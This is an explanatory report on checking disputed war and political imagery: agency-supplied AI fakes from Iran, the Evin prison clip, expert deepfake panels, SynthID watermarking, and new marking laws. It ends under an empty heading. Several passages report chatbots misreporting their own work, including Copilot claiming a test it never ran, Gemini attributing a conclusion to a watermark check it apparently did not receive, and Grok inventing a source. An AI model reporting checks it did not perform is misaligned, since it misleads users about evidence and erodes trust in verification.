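People had good reasons to doubt the photographs from Tehran. In 2008 the Revolutionary Guards added a missile to a launch photograph to hide a misfire, and newspapers around the world printed it. Early in the 2026 war, the state-aligned Tehran Times posted a satellite image that appeared to show a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers told the Taipei Times (2026) that it was an AI-manipulated Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain. State forces had also killed thousands of protesters in January, and many Iranians distrusted the state-affiliated photographers who were now documenting deaths from foreign strikes.

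Western newsrooms had published fakes too. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, admit that their employer, DW, had used pictures from an Iranian agency called SalamPix, some of them AI-generated. SalamPix supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which passed the pictures to other agencies that sold them to Der Spiegel, the Dutch broadcaster RTL and others. One fake showed smoke over a Tehran street after a supposed missile strike. Another showed a gunman firing at protesters in January, a scene that would hurt the Iranian government, so the fakes did not all favour one side.

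Kaptur's *A question of trust* explains how the pictures got through. The Dutch agency ANP handles around 60,000 images a day from 129 partners, too many to check individually, so agencies vet a supplier once and then trust what it sends. An Iranian photographer later admitted adding pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards to the supply without labelling them. Agencies in the same network also caught the problem. After a tip from the Belgian agency Belga, ANP checked the files and blocked about 1,000 SalamPix pictures.

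The 1,000 were not necessarily all fake. Der Spiegel had the forensics company Neuramancer examine five suspicious pictures. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* reports that three were probably AI-generated and that a fourth contained traces of an AI image tool. The fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no sign of manipulation.

Abaca had also distributed the Niloofar Square photographs, so readers could not tell from its name whether a picture was genuine. Its mistake with SalamPix did not show that Kouchari's work was fake, either. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Tuquero (2026) that Iranian propaganda is biased and covertly placed but "rarely wholly invented." A sceptical reader should therefore pay at least as much attention to the caption and what the photographer left out as to the pixels.

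Alimardani and Rigot give an example from another war. In May 2025, people claimed that a video of Palestinians cheering at an aid site in Rafah was AI-generated. Hany Farid found no sign that it was. The video was propaganda for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which ran the site, and viewers had good reason to distrust it, but the footage was real.

Visual clues can mislead in the same way. DW's journalists noticed that the writing in the Tehran street scene was not in any language, which is strong evidence that the image isn't a photograph of real signs. But Bluesky users made a similar argument about Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money for his family in Gaza, pointing to the garbled English on his blanket. The blanket was real, and misspelled English is common on cheap textiles.

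### What an AI should answer

If a user uploads ERFI's analysis to a chatbot and asks whether it proves that the Times published a fake, the chatbot can firmly say no. Parts of the Instagram page are visible in the image, so the test was not run on the original photograph. The normal map would have looked just as strange for a genuine picture. A reader who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of fakery before seeing the analysis should still think so afterwards.

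Showing that the analysis is wrong does not show that the photograph is real. To establish that, the chatbot would need to look for the photographer's name, the original file and other pictures of the event. By 11 March it could have found the Times's statement and other agencies' photographs of crowds in Tehran, and answered that the picture was very probably genuine. In the first hour it might have found neither. In that case it should have said that the analysis was worthless and declined to judge whether the photograph was real.

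The Niloofar Square heatmaps are harder, because most people would not notice anything wrong with them. A chatbot should ask which program made the map, from which file, and whether someone else can repeat the test. If the user cannot answer, the chatbot should not treat the map as evidence. Even with a real detector's score, the chatbot should warn that such tools sometimes flag genuine war photographs. It should never present a heatmap it has drawn as a measurement, or claim to have run a test it did not run, as Copilot did with the earthquake photograph.

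These answers may seem to favour established news organisations. After SalamPix, a chatbot should not treat a famous newspaper's name as proof, but it can give weight to evidence that outsiders can examine, such as Vakili's photographs. Henk van Ess wrote for GIJN that misplaced certainty is more dangerous than honest uncertainty, but a chatbot cannot avoid the problem by always abstaining, because being vague about a worthless heatmap helps the person who posted it.

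Content credentials would give the chatbot more evidence, and anlen and Alimardani want photo agencies to adopt at least basic requirements for them. A signed record could have shown what Kouchari changed when he edited the photograph, though a reader would still have needed the second photographer to confirm the scene.

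## Experts assess an Israeli minister's video of Evin prison

The disputed photographs from Niloofar Square and Enghelab Square were genuine. On 23 June 2025, during an earlier war, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted a video that was probably AI-generated, although the attack it appeared to show did happen that day.

Israel had bombed Tehran's Evin prison, where Iran holds many political prisoners, on the eleventh day of a twelve-day war between the two countries. The six-second black-and-white clip looks like security-camera footage and shows an explosion destroying the entrance gate. Saar wrote that Israel had warned Iran to stop targeting civilians, and ended with "Viva la libertad, carajo!", Spanish for "Long live freedom, damn it!" DW found that the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD had featured or referred to the clip. The outlets later deleted the footage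 and added disclaimers.

### Why the video was probably fake

The best evidence against the video was an old photograph of the prison gates. Alimardani and Gregory (2025) wrote in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that the clip contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021. DW found a matching picture in a Voice of America article from May 2023 and an X post from January 2023. Both accounts can be right if the photograph was already old in 2023, and either way it existed long before the strike. The photograph and the video show the same missing tiles beside the entrance and the same bare shrubs in a corner. In June the shrubs at Evin have thick leaves, as they do in pictures of the real damage.

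CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* lists other clues, including an incorrect sign above the door and inconsistencies in the explosion. Hany Farid thought someone had probably put the photograph into an image-to-video generator, which animates a still picture. He also warned that heavy compression made the clip hard to analyse. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of experts run by the human rights group WITNESS, supported the finding that AI had likely created the clip.

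"Likely" is the right word, but the main uncertainty is how the video was made. The leafless shrubs are very strong evidence that no camera recorded this scene in June, but they don't show whether AI or a visual effects artist added the explosion.

Human Rights Watch used satellite images, heat data and witness accounts to establish that Israel did hit the prison, between 11.17 am and 12.18 pm. The Israeli military confirmed the attack the same day, and Iranian authorities said 80 people had died. The clip was misleading because it showed a neat hit on a gate, whereas the real attack, according to Alimardani and Gregory, killed or injured prisoners, visiting relatives, and people who lived nearby or were passing.

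The earliest known copy of the video came from a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to revolt. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, found that one of these accounts posted it at 12.05 pm, while the bombing was still going on. They concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely running the network. The time of the post is not strong evidence that the network knew about the attack in advance, because someone who heard about the first strike at 11.17 had 48 minutes to animate an old photograph, and a generator can do that in a few minutes. But within an hour of the last strike, the same account posted a professionally edited video urging people to go and free the prisoners, which is harder to explain without advance knowledge. None of this evidence shows that Saar knew the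 clip was fake.

### How the Force handles a case

WITNESS set up the Force in March 2023. It serves journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups, who often have neither good detectors nor anyone to interpret the results. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* (2024) describes an online form that newsrooms with few resources can use to ask for help with "high-impact" clips. The Force then had 15 teams with about 40 experts in video, images, audio or local context. Its manager, shirin anlen, told GIJN that it was less likely to take requests from the New York Times or the Guardian, which have their own investigators. At least one newsroom that used the Evin clip was therefore unlikely to get the Force's help.

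More than one team usually examines a case, and each forms its own view. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's *Expression of interest*, a sign-up form for experts, says that members use their independent judgment. The teams run several detectors, then consider whether something harmless could have caused the result. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video used as evidence against protesters. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, explain that the tool had reacted to blurred areas and a red circle added to point out a detail. The experts recognised these as ordinary editing.

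To check audio, a team may compare the disputed voice with genuine recordings of the same person. This can expose a human impersonator, whom an AI detector would miss. In a case about the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team also compared the leaked recording with an AI clone it had made of his voice.

WITNESS then explains the findings, the method and its limits to the journalist in plain language. Some experts abstain when a file's quality is too poor. A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines snorting cocaine was so degraded that detectors were useless on it, according to *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025).

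WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* promises "timely" analysis but gives no deadline. WITNESS is a non-profit that depends on donors, and GIJN warned applicants that the project had limited capacity.

### The finance minister's voice

The Force's work on two recordings from India shows what this procedure can and can't settle. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, a state leader of India's ruling BJP, released a noisy 26-second recording. In it Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called it "fabricated" and "machine-generated". Three days later Annamalai released a clearer, 56-second recording in which Thiagarajan seemed to criticise his party and praise the BJP, and Thiagarajan rejected that one too.

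Both men were interested parties. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) describes how its reporters sent the recordings to the Force, which arranged three independent tests.

| Team | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Too noisy to judge | Authentic |
| University of Naples Federico II | Beginning matched his voice, the rest less so, perhaps because of noise | Authentic |
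| Reality Defender, a detection company | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The Naples team had compared both recordings with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's genuine speech. Reality Defender pointed to broken sentences and filler words in the second recording, which are common in conversation but rare in a written script. DeepMedia argued that no speech generator of the time could easily produce such a convincing southern Indian accent. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but would be much weaker now, so verdicts like this should include the date they were made.

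The agreement on the second recording is good evidence against Thiagarajan's denial. But the accusation about the $3.6 billion was in the first recording, and the teams did not reach a common answer on that one. The second recording doesn't settle whether the first is real, since a person with one genuine recording can release a fake alongside it.

### What reaches the Force

WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* breaks down the Force's first two years of cases by percentage but doesn't give the total number. Audio made up 64 per cent, video 31 per cent and still images 5 per cent. Partners in Africa sent 30 per cent of the cases, Asia and Europe 28 per cent each, and Latin America 14 per cent. In 36 per cent of cases, some of the most advanced detectors failed to give a reliable result, for reasons such as compression or too little similar material in their training data. In a third of cases, the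 experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing the accounts that had shared a file.

About a third of the cases involve genuine material that politicians or confused viewers have called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). One was the video of Netanyahu at the café. Another was a recording of a campaign speech in Ghana, which the speaker, a vice-presidential candidate, claimed was doctored. Journalists choose which clips to send, so the figure doesn't measure how common such false accusations are elsewhere. But with so many genuine clips in this caseload, a tool tuned to catch as many fakes as possible would do a lot of damage here.

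An authentic recording can also recirculate with a false caption. Wojciak and anlen report that a Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a leaked recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales was genuine. In May 2026 a Bolivian vice minister presented a Morales recording, possibly the same one, as new. Bolivia Verifica's *Government Presents as Recent an Audio by Evo Morales* found that it consisted of rearranged fragments of an authentic recording from June 2025.

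### WITNESS's standard for detectors

WITNESS drew on these cases to develop a standard called TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. Companies usually advertise a detector's accuracy on test files, but TRIED's six parts assess whether it is useful to a journalist with a low-quality copy and a deadline.

A detector should work on the compressed and noisy files that people share. Forensic experts could not reach a conclusion about a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures because the recording was of poor quality and had background music. The detector should also explain its result, not just give a percentage, and state what it can and cannot detect. That would have helped users of ScamAI and Sightengine, whose makers define "AI-generated" differently.

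Third, the people who need the tool must be able to afford it, understand it and use it in their language. When a picture appeared to show Mexico's president with the drug lord El Chapo, public detectors produced conflicting results, and few local journalists had access to the better tools that resolved the question. Fourth, the tool must be fair. In a case about a former president of Ghana, experts warned that compression combined with darker skin could cause detectors to produce a wrong result.

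Developers should also keep the tool up to date. Some of the Force's teams improved their models after receiving several noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria. Finally, the detector should be one part of a wider investigation. Detectors disagreed about a photo of a Ukrainian soldier supposedly giving a Nazi salute, and analysts had to examine it by hand. The Associated Press reported that he was balancing on his prosthetic limbs.

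TRIED is a checklist, and many of its questions, such as how well a tool handles low-resolution files, have no passing score, so two buyers could use it and disagree about the same product. Buyers would still learn more from it than from a single accuracy figure, because it makes a company say where its detector fails.

Perhaps no detector is good enough for the hardest videos, however well its maker explains it. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers judged 16,038 AI-generated videos without knowing their source. Five reviewers in a row took 633 of them for real. Detectors did little better than chance at telling these 633 from matching genuine videos. They were only 4 per cent of the total, but someone who wants to deceive can generate many versions and post the most convincing one. Many detectors also struggle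 with footage like the Evin clip because their makers designed them to analyse faces. The old photograph of the gate was useful because it did not require anyone to spot AI in the explosion.

### A panel or a chatbot

| | Expert panel | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No fixed deadline | Seconds |
| Reach | A limited number of cases, mostly from journalists and fact-checkers | Anyone, at any hour |
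| Reasons | Methods, limits and disagreements, in writing | Fluent reasons, which may not describe what the model did |
| Independence | Separate teams, some from companies that sell detectors | One company, which also writes the model's instructions |
| Appeal | Experts can re-examine the file and amend the report | The user can object, but the next user may get the old answer |

The chatbot is much faster than a panel and reaches far more people, and a panel cannot match it by working harder. Major outlets had the Evin clip almost at once. ABC News Australia published doubts about it a day later, and DW published its full analysis four days after the strike.

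A fast answer in the first hour could easily have been wrong, though. A chatbot searching the web would have found accurate reports that Israel had bombed the prison and respected news organisations showing the clip, which would have made the clip look genuine. Grok, which many people consulted during that war, made serious errors about other footage. The best quick answer would have been that the strike was confirmed but the video was not. A chatbot could give that answer in seconds if its developer had trained it to check the event and the footage separately.

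Some expert services are open to the public. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit lets anyone submit a suspicious recording or video through WhatsApp (World Economic Forum, 2024), but people still have to examine the submissions. A chatbot can help by passing on a finding that experts have already published, as several did in Full Fact's trial. It doesn't need forensic skill to do this, but it does need a reliable way to match the user's file to the one the experts examined.

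The panel is clearly better at giving reasons. A good example is a report on recordings from Honduras, published in *Hondurasgate* (2026) by the news site Criterio.hn. The report doesn't name the Force, but its format is similar, with separate findings from two companies, DeepMedia and Cauth AI. In the recordings, former president Juan Orlando Hernández, whom Trump had pardoned in 2025, allegedly discusses a propaganda operation and using violence to control the country.

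At first, DeepMedia suspected manipulation in all three recordings, while Cauth AI thought the first was genuine and had doubts about the other two. DeepMedia later gave more detail on each recording and changed its assessment of the first to "probably real". The updated report describes the other two as possibly manipulated but calls the evidence inconclusive. It also notes that Cauth AI's team did not listen to the files, and that some of its detectors may never have been trained on telephone-quality recordings. Readers can use these disclosures to judge how far to trust the findings, but Ñáñez's readers had nothing comparable when he published Gemini's answer.

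### Objections to panels

A small panel has to turn cases away, and whoever picks the cases has some power over which lies get exposed. Giving priority to poorer newsrooms is a defensible way to use that power. The service also depends on donors, so it may shrink when a grant ends. The *Overview of TRIED* warns that detectors deteriorate without steady funding, and asks governments and large companies to pay for their development and subsidise access. If they did, the panel might have to judge footage posted by its own sponsors.

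Commercial ties raise a similar question. In 2023 Rest of World reported that the US Department of Defense used DeepMedia's detectors. Three years later the company was examining recordings that supposedly revealed an American and Israeli plot against left-wing governments in Latin America. There is no sign that this tie affected its findings, and it ended up more inclined to accept one of the recordings as real. But anyone who disliked the result could point to the company's work for the Defense Department, and a check by a second team with no such client would answer that objection better than a promise of impartiality.

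People can also misuse experts' names. The website that published the Honduran recordings cited an analysis by Phonexia, a voice technology company, which then denied having helped to verify them. Drop Site News' *Hondurasgate* reported that another group, Earshot, had found key files authentic "with moderate confidence". That may not contradict the two-team report, since both were cautious and may not have examined all the same files. Still, each political side could quote the experts it preferred, just as X users chose among detectors during the café dispute.

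Experts sometimes disagree. On 15 June 2025, eight days before the Evin strike, Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Some of the Force's detectors found evidence of AI, and its experts noticed physical inconsistencies. BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. The file was a recording of a security-camera screen and had no metadata, so it lacked much of the evidence that might have settled the matter. Alimardani and Gregory, who both work for WITNESS, call the case unresolved rather than side with their own experts. People had confirmed by other means that the strike happened and that it killed and injured civilians.

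## Developers' tools that recognise their own AI images

The experts who disagreed about the Borhan Street video had to judge from the footage alone whether AI had made it. A company can do better with pictures from its own generator, because it can hide a watermark in each one that it knows how to read. Google's watermark, SynthID, has helped to identify fakes on the day they appeared. But it has also been found in pictures of real events, and Google's chatbot has sometimes misreported the watermark reader's results.

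### How SynthID marks a picture

A change too small to see can survive cropping. In a simplified example, a program makes half of a picture's 10,000 pixels one step brighter and the other half one step darker, following a secret pattern. The pixels already vary by about ten steps, so nobody notices. A detector that has the pattern can use it to average over all 10,000 pixels, which shrinks the natural variation to a tenth of a step and makes the one-step mark easy to detect. If someone crops the picture to 2,500 pixels, the variation in the average is a fifth of a step, so the mark is still detectable. At 100 pixels, the variation is as large as the mark, and the detector can no longer tell them apart.

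SynthID learns its pattern instead of using a fixed one. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built it from two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark to a finished picture and a decoder that looks for it. Training adjusts the networks to minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random edit, such as a crop or compression. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder misses a mark (the left-hand term) or finds one that isn't there (the right-hand term). The condition keeps d, the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, to at most ε. Training on edited pictures teaches the decoder to recognise damaged marks. A stronger mark would survive more damage, but people might see it.

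The decoder gives each picture a score, which the system compares with the scores of pictures known to be marked or unmarked. If the score does not clearly fit either group, the system can abstain.

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, including rotations, filters, crops and compression. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000. It found 99.98 per cent of the watermarks after edits of random strength, and 98.06 per cent after the harshest combinations. These are the developers' own figures, and they cover ordinary editing, not deliberate removal. The developers concede that perfect security is impossible. An attacker can use another AI model to redraw a marked picture, which may remove the watermark, or try to forge a watermark on an unmarked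 picture.

An informal outside test had similar results. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tried the watermark check when Google opened it to the public through Gemini. The chatbot recognised all ten slightly edited screenshots of Gemini's images. It failed on an image of New York's Roosevelt Island that a student had heavily cropped and randomly distorted.

With a false-positive rate as low as one in 1,000, a positive result is strong evidence even when marked pictures are rare. If one picture in a hundred were marked, about 91 per cent of positive results would be correct. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged pictures by their appearance and content, the equivalent figure was 28 per cent.

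A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI made a picture, that 30 per cent of AI pictures come from Google's tools, and that 98 per cent of the marks survive. A positive result raises the viewer's estimate to more than 99 per cent. A negative result lowers it only to 41 per cent, because most AI pictures never had Google's mark.

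### False pictures of Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026 President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. No official photograph came out that morning, and fakes circulated instead. The most widely shared one showed Maduro between two men in fatigues, one with the initials of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) on his uniform. Benny Johnson, a conservative activist, posted it on Facebook, where users shared his post 14,000 times.

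Many copies of the image looked like a photograph of a television screen, with a date stamp and a grainy texture. The EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) reports that checkers found the SynthID watermark in a clearer copy, but only in small areas, perhaps because someone had added these effects to make the image look authentic. PolitiFact found uncropped copies, and Gemini detected the watermark in those too. The EBU's checkers also examined an Instagram slideshow of sharper pictures of Maduro on an airfield, and the watermark reader flagged large parts of every picture with very high confidence.

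The watermark was especially useful that morning because there was no genuine photograph to compare with the fakes. Evidence independent of Google came later. On 5 January an X user named Ian Weber, who calls himself an "AI video art enthusiast", wrote that he had created the DEA picture with AI. Genuine photographs of Maduro in custody show him with the head of the DEA, who is not in fatigues.

Here the watermark was enough to show that people should not treat the pictures as photographs of the arrest, but it could not show whether the arrest had happened. Maduro had been arrested, so anyone who concluded from the fakes that he was still free would have been wrong.

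### Watermarks on pictures of real people and events

In March 2026 Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not appeared in public since taking office five days earlier, and people speculated that he had been injured in the strikes that killed his father. Iranian media published a portrait of him, which also appeared on a new X account in his name. NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports* relays the findings of Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist at BBC Verify. Google's detector found a SynthID watermark in the portrait, and a reverse image search on a cropped copy found what appeared to be the original, a photo several years old of Khamenei at a pro-government rally. Someone seemed to have used AI to remove the crowd and background.

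Sardarizadeh wrote that AI appeared to have manipulated the image, which is more accurate than the headline's word "generated". The watermark alone could not have shown which description was right or how old the portrait was. Its age was the most politically important fact about it, because an old photograph is no evidence of Khamenei's condition in March, with or without AI editing.

In another picture from that month, a US pilot who has just parachuted from his jet kneels in front of a Kuwaiti man. News outlets published it, although the pilot seems to have only four fingers on each hand. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, report that AFP's fact-checkers found SynthID in it. But the scene appears to be real. A video of it had been circulating since 2 March, the day Kuwait reportedly shot down three US warplanes by mistake,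 and satellite images confirmed the location. AFP also found an earlier, blurry copy on Telegram that otherwise matched the picture exactly. Someone had probably used Google's AI to sharpen this copy, and the AI had invented details, including the wrong number of fingers.

A reader who relied only on the watermark would have wrongly dismissed the incident. However, sharpening can mislead. In an AI-sharpened frame from a video of the Pretti shooting, one of AFP's examples, some viewers mistook the phone in Pretti's hand for a weapon. A picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq also carried SynthID and began as a real photograph, but the original shows a far smaller fire. The watermark check gives the same positive result for the slightly clearer picture of the pilot and the picture of the greatly enlarged fire, so a checker has to find the originals to tell these edits apart.

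Anyone who wants to discredit genuine evidence can exploit this by asking a chatbot to sharpen a real photograph of an atrocity and posting the result. People who check that copy will find the watermark, and many will conclude that AI invented the atrocity. AFP reports no such motive behind the pilot picture, but the method requires no technical skill.

### Google's chatbot fails to recognise a Google image

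A watermark helps only if the tool people consult looks for it. In 2025 Filipinos were searching for Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker charged in a multibillion-dollar corruption case over flood-control projects. A picture appeared to show him in Portugal. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) reports that people asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot in its search engine, whether the picture was real, and the chatbot said it was.

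AFP traced the picture, which had more than a million views, to a web developer in the Philippines. He said he had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. He also said he was shocked by how many people had shared it, and he added "AI generated" to his post. AI Mode's mistake could have misled people about where a wanted man was, because a genuine recent photograph would have been evidence that he had left the country.

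Nothing in AFP's account suggests that AI Mode checked for a watermark, so the mistake is not evidence that SynthID failed. AI Mode probably judged the picture by its appearance and by what it found online, and chatbots often get such judgements wrong. But users had good reason to expect Google's chatbot to recognise a picture made with Google's AI. Google did not answer AFP's questions.

NewsGuard tested a similar expectation with videos from Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since discontinued. Every Sora video carried a visible logo that moved around the frame. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), analysts made 20 Sora videos of claims they knew to be false and used a free online tool to remove the logo from a copy of each. They then asked three chatbots about both versions of each video, once with "is this real" and once with "is this AI-generated". The table shows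 how often each chatbot failed to identify the videos as AI-generated.

| Chatbot | Failures with the logo | Failures without the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% (38 of 40) |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% (37 of 40) |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% (31 of 40) |

The chatbots recognised AI-generated videos mainly when a visible logo identified them. Grok sometimes failed even then, and it attributed one video about Chinese fighter jets to "Sora News", which does not exist. When the logo was absent, ChatGPT and Gemini both treated a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old as consistent with news reports or confirmed by them.

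NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures, which is harsh on a chatbot that abstains because it cannot tell whether a video is real. But the chatbots seldom admitted that they could not detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5 per cent of the tests, Gemini in 10 per cent and Grok in 13 per cent. ChatGPT should have told its users what an OpenAI spokesman, Niko Felix, told NewsGuard, which is that it "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated." The test also included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score.

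Gemini did much better with pictures from Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro. Chomnalez and Marchl report that it recognised five out of five after analysts had removed the watermarks, presumably only the visible ones, as Google's hidden watermark, SynthID, is designed to survive removal tools. Five pictures are too few to establish a success rate, since a detector that worked 80 per cent of the time would have a 33 per cent chance of getting all five right. But the contrast with Sora makes sense, because Gemini could look for SynthID in the pictures and had no equivalent for OpenAI's videos. Google's spokesman, Elijah Lawal, said the company had announced verification only for its own content.

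### How fact-checkers use OpenAI's tool

OpenAI now adds a SynthID watermark to its images as well as content credentials, because a screenshot removes the credentials but often leaves the watermark intact. In July the company extended the watermark and its public checking website to audio, which could help with disputed recordings of politicians' voices.

The two companies use the same watermarking technology, but each checks only for its own marks, so a person with a suspicious picture has to try both tools. According to OpenAI's help page, its tool can also miss the company's own output if the file predates the system, comes from an unsupported product, or has been cropped or compressed too much. Coverage also varies when people use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI recommends uploading the original file, and it offers newsrooms and fact-checkers higher limits on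 automated checks.

In July 2026, during the delayed state funeral of Iran's former supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, social media users shared a picture of an enormous crowd around his coffin. Fact Crescendo's *AI-Generated Image and Video Falsely Shared as Real Footage* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in the picture but no content credentials, as one would expect of a file that had passed through social media. The fact-checkers treated the watermark as confirmation that AI had generated the picture, but OpenAI does not claim that the watermark shows this. A real photograph of the funeral sharpened with ChatGPT could have given the same result.

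Their other evidence closed much of that gap. The writing on the banners resembled Persian script but was meaningless, and BBC footage showed the coffin travelling by car inside a barriered area, unlike in the picture. The article also said that the funeral was real and that large crowds had attended. A chatbot that reports a watermark should likewise distinguish between the image and the event, because the label "AI-generated" alone would have encouraged people to think that Iran had faked the mourning.

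### What California and the European Union require

California now requires developers to provide tools like OpenAI's. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, although *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, gives the date as 1 August. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the act at first covered AI generators with more than a million monthly users. Their developers had to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and provide a free public detection tool.

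A second law, SB 1000, changed these duties with immediate effect on 30 September. The text published by CalMatters (2026) removes the user threshold and the visible-label option. It requires each developer to provide a free "disclosure verification tool" that lets people check whether that developer's system created or altered a file. The hidden mark must give the developer's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Developers must make the mark extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. Government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

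Distinguishing between created and altered images could have helped with the Kuwait picture, since readers who saw it recorded as "altered" would have known to look for an original. But the law exempts "minor modification", which includes cropping, colour changes and sharpening. Ordinary sharpening increases the contrast along edges that are already in a photograph. The AI that processed the pilot picture apparently generated new parts of a face and hands, and it isn't clear whether a court would call that sharpening. Enlarging the fire at Erbil would clearly not qualify as minor modification.

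In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, and older systems had until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, as Faegre Drinker (2026) notes. Article 50 also requires people and organisations to disclose when they use AI to make deepfakes, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

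In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code with more detailed guidance, including the use of several layers of marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026), and OpenAI is among the signatories.

These rules should make marks more common, which would make a missing mark somewhat more informative. They will do little to stop propagandists who download a model and remove the part that adds the watermark. California's rules for large social media platforms begin in January 2027 and those for cameras in 2028, so for now a person who sees a disputed picture in a feed usually has to save it and check it elsewhere. The marking rules also don't require a general chatbot to check for a watermark before telling a user that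 a picture is real.

### When a company checks its own product

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini gave three different answers in one day when the outlet's reporters asked it to check the White House picture for SynthID. Gemini first said that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture. Later it called the same file "an authentic photograph", without mentioning SynthID, and described the crying woman as stoic. Less than an hour after that, it said SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI.

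The picture could be recognised as doctored without SynthID. Comparing it with Noem's version showed the change, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer said he had been there and she had not cried. A White House spokesperson replied only that "The memes will continue." It was unclear whether someone had used Google's product to doctor the picture. Google could not reproduce the first answer and never explained the discrepancy. The Intercept had no independent way to look for the watermark and had not kept the exact wording of its prompt.

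The watermark reader may not have been at fault. Noem's photograph was also in the first chat, so Gemini could have detected the difference between the pictures and attributed its conclusion to a SynthID reading it never received. Chatbots have invented forensic checks before. Or the first reading may have been correct and the later ones missed the watermark. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

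In July the fact-checker Maarten Schenk found a fault in how Gemini reported watermarks. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) describes uploading AI-generated and genuine files one after the other and asking about the watermark each time. Gemini gave every later file in the chat the same result as the first, so a fake passed if it followed a genuine picture, and a real photograph failed if it followed an AI-generated one. His colleagues reproduced the fault, and Google told them on 16 July that it had fixed it. The false-positive rate of one in 1,000 applies to the decoder and doesn't cover mistakes a chatbot makes when it passes on the result. Schenk suspected that building the watermark reader into a chatbot had caused the problem, and noted that OpenAI's tool was a separate website. By November Google had a public checking site too, and X users tried Khanna's football photo on it.

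Developers also have a conflict of interest when they check for their own images. Google had a commercial reason to prefer a finding that its product had not helped the White House humiliate a protester. In another case, a company might prefer to find its mark, to show how responsible it is. Nothing suggests that Google changed the answer about Levy Armstrong, but a reader who distrusts the company has only its word for that, and a government that dislikes a result can point this out.

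Google could publish the decoder, but that would also help forgers. Gowal and colleagues explain that people with access to a decoder can adjust a picture until the mark disappears or a false one appears, and that limiting the number of checks makes such attacks harder. A company could instead give an outside laboratory controlled access to the decoder and its logs. SB 1000 doesn't require this, but it allows something similar, since a developer can meet its duty by sending users to a third party's tool. A laboratory with that access could have tested the White House picture and reported which of Gemini's three answers was right.

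## Grok as an everyday fact-checker on X

Many people on X check a suspicious post by replying to it, tagging Grok and asking, "is this true?" Grok answers in public, usually within about a minute. Some of its errors made the news, as when it said photographs of hungry children in Gaza were from Yemen. These cases don't show how often Grok is right, but because the exchanges are public, researchers have collected them in bulk to measure it.

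### Who asks, and how often

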